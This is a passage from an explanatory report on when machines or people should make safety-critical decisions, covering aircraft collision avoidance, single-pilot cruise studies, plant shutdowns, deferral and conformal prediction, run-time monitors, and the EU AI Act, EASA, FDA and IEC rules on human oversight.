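Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn or are concentrating on a target. The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system that can prevent this without the pilot's help. A computer uses the aircraft's position, speed and direction and a stored terrain map to calculate continually whether a last-moment recovery would still clear the ground. When almost no margin remains, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can override it. The system does not protect against obstacles missing from its map, which may include new masts or cranes.

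An automatic system reacts quickly, so it can wait longer before acting, which makes it more accurate. Suppose that 1,000 dives look dangerous ten seconds before impact and that pilots would recover from 998 of them unaided. A system that took over at ten seconds would be needed in only two of them. By two seconds before impact, nearly all of the 998 pilots will have pulled up, so most of the dives that still trigger the system will be real emergencies. A warning to the pilot has to come earlier because people need time to react, so it will produce more false alarms.

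Automatic shutdown in a process plant follows the same logic over a longer period. The safety system can close valves or stop pumps when a level, pressure or temperature reading reaches the trip point, but it cannot run the plant. Operators can usually intervene by shutting the plant down earlier themselves or by bypassing the system, for instance to test a sensor. They need bypasses for maintenance, but forgetting to remove one leaves the plant unprotected.

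An automatic shutdown can be no more reliable than its sensors. At Texas City, the level reading fell while the tower overfilled, and a shutdown triggered by the same transmitter would not have worked. A plant can use three sensors and shut down when any two detect danger, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. The revised MCAS can do nothing when its two sensors disagree, but a plant cannot rely on that solution because doing nothing could lead to an explosion.

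### Flying with one pilot in cruise

Airlines and regulators also have to decide how many people should be ready to take over from the automation. According to AviTrader's *Single-pilot commercial flights on hold until at least 2030*, Airbus and Dassault Aviation asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to allow one pilot to fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. The industry calls this arrangement extended minimum-crew operations.

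EASA commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot alone at the controls for part of the cruise could be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls throughout. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) reviewed earlier research, conducted interviews and a large survey, and ran two simulator experiments. They examined events that can occur in cruise, from a passenger's illness to an engine fire, and asked what would change if one pilot were alone for about 150 minutes.

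European rules already let a pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. The pilot must then wait another 20 minutes before taking over. The proposal would extend this practice to a period more than three times as long.

#### The hazards

A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep. In an older simulation, second pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect this as well as a person could. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

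How often such episodes occur depends heavily on what people count. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. But pilots in the study's survey noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 40,000 times as often. At that rate, subtle incapacitation would occur in about one solo period in 200. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably included much ordinary tiredness. Still, nobody systematically reports partial incapacitation, and a pilot flying alone would have no colleague to notice it.

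The same companion report gives American figures for the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, another pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 recorded cases of incapacitation. The 32 cases in charter and similar flying led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. This is good evidence that a second pilot helps, but the figures come from accident data and may omit solo pilots who recovered in time. They also do not show how much a sleeping second pilot would help.

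People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called sleep inertia. A pilot woken from rest should therefore not take control immediately, but most pilots in one experiment found it hard to wait for a fixed recovery period before getting involved in a problem. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. The pilot flying alone would also have to stay seated for 150 minutes, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

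Finally, nobody would check the lone pilot's decisions. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes experiments on workload and decisions during normal flight and failures. One pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a solo period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants. Pilots who called their colleague back early also had a lower workload than those who waited.

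#### The finding and the dispute

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that flying with a lone pilot is unsafe. They could not judge how well the systems meant to support that pilot would work because manufacturers had not given them details. EASA accepts the conclusion for current cockpits and says that new technology must first prove its value in flights with two pilots.

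Manufacturers base their case on the record of automation. ICCAIA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2022), a paper from the aerospace industry's international council, points out that the newest generations of airliners have lower fatal accident rates. It argues that better automation, monitoring, training and procedures can make one pilot sufficient during uncritical parts of the cruise. Airbus also says that pilots on long flights could balance work and rest better, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*.

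The low accident rates are evidence for automation combined with two pilots, so they cannot show that automation can replace one of them. The argument about rest is more plausible. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* reports a union survey in which three in four European pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit. Planned sleep in a proper bed might reduce this, but the survey also shows how easily a pilot left alone at night could fall asleep. In the simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period.

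Pilots' unions want two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that automation should assist the crew instead of replacing part of it. The federations stress that two pilots adapt together to unexpected events, and that junior pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones. They see the proposal as a way to cut labour costs and call its risks intolerable, a stronger conclusion about risk than the study reached.

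Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. Niles notes in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* that unions see reduced crews as a threat to jobs as well as safety. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also lengthened pilots' permitted working hours.

EASA's plan to try the technology with two pilots first is sensible because engineers could compare a monitoring system's alerts with the second pilot's observations. But sudden, complete incapacitation is too rare to provide many tests, so much of the evidence would have to come from tiredness and simulated illness.

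A recent American case shows that safety conditions also have to work in daily use. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. About 1,250 aircraft were affected, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) reports that pilots had widely broken the exemption's conditions and that there had been fatal accidents. These jets are not airliners, and their pilots flew alone from take-off to landing. But pilots under pressure might also ignore a fixed recovery period after sleep.

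### Imminent and distant dangers

The strongest candidates for automatic action are systems that directly measure a danger seconds or minutes away. A terrain system uses an aircraft's present motion to calculate where it will be in two seconds, and a level sensor measures how full a tank is. An implanted defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm, which may leave the patient unconscious, and gives a shock. Such measurements can be wrong, as happened on the 737 MAX, but engineers can compare sensors and test the equipment many times.

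A statistical prediction of a distant event depends on records of similar cases, and it may take years to find out whether it was right. But when the danger is distant, there is also time to find out more before deciding whether to act.

Suppose a model estimates a 1 percent chance that a pump will cause a $500 million explosion within 30 days. This is above the 0.2 percent threshold, so if the only choice were between a $1 million shutdown and doing nothing, the plant should shut down. But if the risk is spread evenly over the 30 days, waiting one day for an inspection adds an expected loss of only about $170,000. If the inspection would find the pump sound nine times in ten, the plant would usually avoid the $1 million shutdown. If the same 1 percent risk fell within the next minute, nobody could inspect the pump in time, and the plant should shut down at once.

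People can also waste the time they have. FlightGlobal reports that in December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if uncorrected. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the agency also concluded that 99 of 100 crews could respond correctly within ten seconds under its revised procedure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

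This decision belonged with people because they had time to question the assumption about crews and consider evidence outside the calculation. Leaving it to them did not make it a good decision, however, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The controllers who wanted to move Washington's helicopter route waited much longer, without success. When a danger is distant, a named person should therefore have to decide by a set date.

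The table applies the six considerations to an imminent and a distant danger in each of three fields.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Needless action / missed event | Data | Facts outside the data | Can a person detect an error? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a fighter up before it hits the ground | About 2 seconds | Yes | Spoiled manoeuvre / death of the pilot | Measured motion and a terrain map | New obstacles | Rarely in time | Machine, with a pilot override |
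| Move a helicopter route after repeated close encounters | Months | Yes | Longer flights / midair collision | Good radar tracks, incomplete reports | Many, including local habits | Yes, from charts and tracks | Regulator, by a set date |
| Give a shock from an implanted defibrillator | Seconds | No | Painful shock / death | Measured heart rhythm | Few | Rarely in time | Machine, with settings chosen by a doctor |
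| Treat a patient for sepsis after an early warning | Minutes to hours | Partly | Unneeded antibiotics / death | Incomplete and affected by doctors' orders | Many, including the patient's appearance | Often, at the bedside | Clinician |
| Stop the flow into an overfilling tank | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but restarting has risks | Lost production / explosion | Measured level, preferably from several sensors | Few | Sometimes, with a second gauge | Operator at the alarm, machine at the trip point |
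| Shut down a unit that a model expects to fail within a month | Days | Yes, but restarting has risks | Lost production / explosion | Few past failures, some unreported | Many, including recent repairs | Often, by inspection | Engineer, by a set date |

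## Technical and legal limits on automated decisions

An organisation that lets a machine act can still limit which cases the machine handles, what it may do and when it must stop. Engineers build some of these limits into the system. Laws and standards add others, although many of the legal limits do not apply yet.

### Handing a case to a person

Deferral means that a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A system should defer when

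model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of delay

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need a scan for blood clots, and counts a missed clot as 20 times as bad as a needless scan. If the model estimates the probability of a clot as p, skipping the scan has an expected loss of 20p and ordering it has an expected loss of 1 − p, measured in needless scans. The model would select the option with the smaller loss. If a doctor's mistakes cause an average loss of 0.3 and waiting for the doctor adds 0.1, the model should defer whenever that smaller loss is above 0.4. It would skip the scan when the probability of a clot is below 2 percent, order one when it is above 60 percent, and refer the patient to the doctor in between.

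The penalty for delay depends on how busy the doctor is. If it rose to 0.5 on a crowded night, the model would defer only when its estimate was between 4 and 20 percent, so it would act alone more often when staff had the least time to notice its mistakes.

The rule relies on the model's own estimate of expected loss, so it fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives a patient a 1 percent chance of a clot when the true chance is 10 percent, perhaps because the patient has a rare condition missing from the training data. The model calculates an expected loss of 0.2 and skips the scan. The true expected loss is 2, five times the loss from asking the doctor. Under-reporting can similarly push an estimate below the 2 percent threshold, so that the doctor never reviews the case.

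A hospital can look for such errors by sending doctors a random sample of the cases that the model would otherwise have decided alone. If the model gives 10,000 patients an average risk of 1 percent and doctors scan 200 of them at random, they should find about two clots. Finding ten would be strong evidence that the model underestimated the risk, but the hospital still would not know which other patients the model had misjudged.

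### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other researchers developed, replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The method works with any model, including one whose probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Suppose engineers have a model that diagnoses pump faults, and 199 past faults that they did not use to train it. They go through the following steps:

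1. For each past fault, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. They sort the 199 scores from lowest to highest and take the 180th as a cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new pump, they list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least a 15 percent chance.

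If the new fault resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It has a 180 in 200 chance of falling at or below the cutoff, so the list has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true fault. In general, for an accepted error rate α,

P(true answer is in the list) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new type of pump, a change in maintenance or a move to another plant can break this assumption. The guarantee applies to the recorded diagnosis, so if mechanics often wrote "bearing" when the seal had failed, the list would reliably contain the wrong diagnosis.

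Even when the assumption holds, 90 percent is an average over all cases. If common faults make up nine-tenths of cases and the list contains the true fault in 98 percent of them, it could contain the true fault in only 18 percent of the rare cases. Engineers can calibrate separately for a rare fault, but a useful 99 percent guarantee then needs at least 99 recorded examples of that fault. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by always including the fault in the list.

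One-item lists can be wrong more than 10 percent of the time even when 90 percent of all lists contain the true fault. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pumps get a one-item list, and 900 of the 1,000 lists contain the true fault. If 396 of the 400 longer lists contain it, only 504 of the one-item lists do, or 84 percent. Engineers who want the machine to act on one-item lists and defer on longer ones need to measure the error rate among the one-item lists directly.

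### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Unlike deferral and conformal prediction, run-time assurance limits a system without relying on the model's own scores. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the process while a simple monitor checks whether the process is staying within its operating envelope, the range of allowed conditions and actions. If the process gets too close to the edge of that range, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified thoroughly.

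The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. For a tank whose level must not exceed a limit,

takeover level = limit − fastest rise × (detection time + response time) − sensor error

Suppose the level must not exceed 10 metres and can rise by 2 centimetres a second. The monitor checks it every second, the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close and the gauge can be wrong by 5 centimetres. The monitor must then start closing the valve when the gauge reads 9.53 metres. Engineers can calculate this threshold without knowing how the neural network chooses its actions. They do not need millions of hours of failure-free operation from the network, because they assume that it may take the worst possible action at any moment.

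The argument depends on the other figures being correct. If corrosion made the valve take 40 seconds to close, the monitor would have to act when the level was 40 centimetres lower, and a takeover at 9.53 metres could come too late. A wide margin guards against this but causes more needless takeovers, which may lead managers to narrow it again. The backup also needs a safe state it can bring the system to. A tank can stop filling, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to control it.

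Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes a design in which safety monitors, developed by traditional engineering methods, keep a machine-learning system's behaviour within limits. The authority warns that systems that adjust their own behaviour in use would be much harder to certify.

This approach suits dangers that engineers can express as a limit on something measurable, but nobody can set an equally clear limit for the condition of a patient who "looks wrong" to a nurse.

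### Adding an inspection but not cancelling one

A company can also give a model one-way authority, which lets it bring an inspection forward or trigger an extra one but not cancel one that is already due. If the model misses every fault, the company still has its normal inspection schedule and has lost only the cost of the extra inspections.

In the earlier example of under-reporting, site B had twice as many incidents as site A but half as many reports. A model that could cancel inspections would tend to cancel them at B, the more dangerous site. If the model could only add inspections, it would send extra inspectors to A. That would waste effort, but B would not get fewer inspections by failing to report incidents.

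This protection disappears if the total number of inspections is fixed, because every extra visit to A then takes an inspector away from another site. Managers need to set aside staff for the inspections the model recommends, and check that inspectors do not assume a site is safe because the model has not recommended one. Inspections also carry some risk, because a mechanic can damage a sound component while opening it up.

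Barring a model from cancelling inspections also gives up the savings that often justify buying it. A company can test whether cancellations would be safe by carrying out every scheduled inspection and recording which ones the model would have cancelled. If there were 3,000 of these and none found a serious fault, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such inspections would find one.

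### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Researchers at Tufts tested Epic's sepsis model this way so that its alerts could not influence treatment. A silent trial uses only the data that reach the model in time, so it can expose delayed laboratory results or missing readings that a test on old records would hide.

Local testing is necessary because a threshold that works in one hospital may be far too high or low in another. If a hospital expects its sepsis model to catch about 60 percent of cases, it needs about 92 cases to measure this to within 10 percentage points. If 3.3 percent of patients develop sepsis, a silent trial would need about 2,800 hospital stays, or about 11,000 to halve the margin of error. Reviewers should also read a random sample of charts for missed sepsis, since a trial that relies on recorded diagnoses will repeat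 any errors in them.

A silent trial, in which staff do not see the model's alerts, cannot show how they will respond or whether patients will benefit. A hospital could next show the alerts on randomly chosen wards and compare outcomes. It should decide beforehand what results would make it stop, because it may be reluctant to abandon a system it has already spent money on. Explosions and midair collisions are so rare that no practical trial would include enough of them to measure a model's sensitivity.

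### Legal status in late 2026

Regulators mostly leave the choice of technique to developers and concentrate on responsibilities and evidence. The main rules differ greatly in legal force.

| Rule | Who has to act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Binding law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
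| EASA's proposal of November 2025 | Organisations that want to use AI in aviation | Proposal |
| EASA's concept paper of June 2026 | The same organisations | Draft guidance |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Software makers | Final but non-binding guidance on a binding law |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Makers of safety equipment and plant operators | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them |

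### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

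These duties cover much of what a person needs for real control, but neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or requires a test of how many errors the overseer catches. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, as the experiment with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed. A hospital could meet the wording of both articles and still have reviewers who approve almost everything.

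The Act is stronger on data. Article 10 requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure, which should make it harder to use cost as a proxy for illness without noticing. They must also identify relevant gaps and ensure that the data are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. A developer who knew that hospitals had recorded only a third of patient harm would struggle to call those records complete. But Article 10 does not specifically require an audit to find the reporting rate, so a developer who did not check might not know how much harm went unrecorded.

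These EU AI Act duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS, which attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight, risk management and automatic logging among the postponed duties.

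The stand-alone group includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and software for triaging emergency patients. It does not explicitly include refineries or chemical plants. Factory equipment may come under separate machinery law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 that machinery makers should not have to follow both sets of rules. The final amendment's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it also changes the EU's machinery and aviation regulations.

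### European aviation rules

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends European aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, which EASA is preparing.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
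|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1 | Helps with gathering information, analysis or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Works with a person and takes some decisions or actions automatically | Oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

People can override the system at level 3A but not at level 3B. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flying school says that EASA expects no level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035, and expects level 3B approvals in 2050.

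#### The November 2025 proposal

The proposal covers level 1 systems, which assist people, and level 2 systems, which work with them. Organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system may operate and show that its training and test data represent them. They would have to keep the training and test data independent of each other, trace where the data came from and monitor the system in service. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical a function AI may perform. It would not allow a certified system to keep learning during operations, so developers would have to retrain it separately and document the change.

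The proposal is not yet binding. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular fields such as flight operations and air traffic management. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

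The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can impose extra requirements, called special conditions, on individual projects whose designs existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explains that the agency was already applying its earlier guidance this way. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were also writing guidelines for machine learning in aircraft systems and planned to publish them in June 2026.

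The European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This position conflicts with level 2, in which a system takes some decisions under human oversight. It is easier to defend for choosing a diversion airport than for avoiding a collision seconds away, when a pilot's intervention can make things worse. The association also objects to systems whose reasoning nobody can trace, and that objection applies in both cases.

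#### The June 2026 draft

In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends its work to level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is elsewhere or absent. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. The concept paper shows developers what evidence EASA may want, but it does not authorise flights without pilots.

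#### The human role and the data

EASA writes in its paper for regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts and the ability to override the system and recover from a failure. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a pilot flying alone in cruise, that would mean testing whether a sleeping colleague could wake in time to help. The question is a good one, but the paper is advice and sets no pass mark.

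EASA also suggests that software tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable if a mechanic inspects every component that a model classifies as sound. It would be unsafe if the mechanic only read and signed the model's list, but a company that wanted to avoid the cost of qualification would have a reason to count that as verification.

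The proposal's data-quality requirements are detailed, but they do not solve under-reporting. Training data can represent every airport, season and aircraft type and still omit the close calls that pilots never reported. The pilots' union wants a ban on using pilots' data to punish them, which could make pilots less afraid to report.

### US guidance on clinical decision support

American law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with medical information such as test results or published guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. A maker whose product meets all four conditions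 does not need FDA clearance to sell it.

FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the law in other ways. It replaced a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

#### Whether a clinician can review the advice

The FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software, which patients it is for, what inputs it needs and how good those inputs must be. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for each patient. A doctor who sees that a lactate result is missing can then decide how much to rely on the software's recommendation.

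The FDA does not think a clinician can independently review the basis for a software recommendation in an urgent decision, so software for critical, time-sensitive tasks does not qualify for the exemption from device rules. One of its examples is a program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the program predicts long-term risk, but it does if the same program predicts an event within 24 hours. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls a nurse to the bedside would probably count as a device.

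In its 2022 guidance, the FDA counted urgency against software under a different condition, the one about supporting a professional's decision. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language about urgency in 2026 but left at least one instance, possibly by mistake, so makers of urgent alerts still have good reason to expect regulation.

The test has a sensible aim, but the guidance cites only one paper, from 2004, for its claim that automation bias increases when people have little time. Extra time also does not guarantee that people will check, as the experiment in Pakistan showed.

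The test also concerns what the maker intends the clinician to be able to do. The FDA notes that makers may sometimes need usability testing, but it does not recommend that they always measure how often clinicians catch a wrong answer. The guidance also does not govern how hospitals staff their wards, so a hospital could give each doctor one minute to use software designed for a careful ten-minute review.

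The guidance would help a clinician notice that a model had been trained on patients very different from their own. It is less useful against under-reporting, because a maker could supply all the recommended information without estimating how many events were missing from the model's training records.

#### Generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that summarises a patient's chart would rank low on independence, while one that changed a drug dose would rank high.

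The paper imposes no duties. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* counts 26 questions for public comment and notes that some of the ideas for monitoring devices after sale may require new legal powers. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI and finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

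### Functional-safety standards in industry

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. A plant operator decides how much each automatic shutdown must reduce the risk, engineers show that the design is reliable enough, and staff test the shutdown regularly. Regulators often treat the standards as good practice even where no law names them.

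Neither standard offers an established way to give a neural network responsibility for a shutdown. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it at the top three of its four safety levels. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 now describes the risks of AI and ways to test it. According to slides by the consultancy exida (2025), the report contains no requirements, but its content will become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508. The car industry already has a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers data, testing and measures during operation.

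Until then, the simplest approach for a plant is to keep the learned model outside the shutdown system. The model can adjust flows for efficiency while a conventional trip protects the tank, as in run-time assurance. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, so engineers cannot use a model's strong performance to justify a much weaker trip.

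The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Nuclear regulators are also studying the safety of AI, and Britain's has published a report by the consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists challenges that include unexpected behaviour and people's tendency to credit AI with understanding it lacks.

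In industry, engineers normally count an operator's response to an alarm as protection only if the operator has enough time, a clear instruction and an alarm that does not depend on the equipment that failed. They would usually not count the response of an operator who had only 40 seconds to diagnose a fault, however experienced the operator was.

These standards also come closest to dealing with missing events. IEC 61511 requires operators to compare how often a safety system has to act, and how often it fails, with the rates engineers assumed in the design. A plant can take both figures from automatic logs instead of waiting for staff to file reports. Somebody still has to read the logs, which managers at Texas City failed to do.
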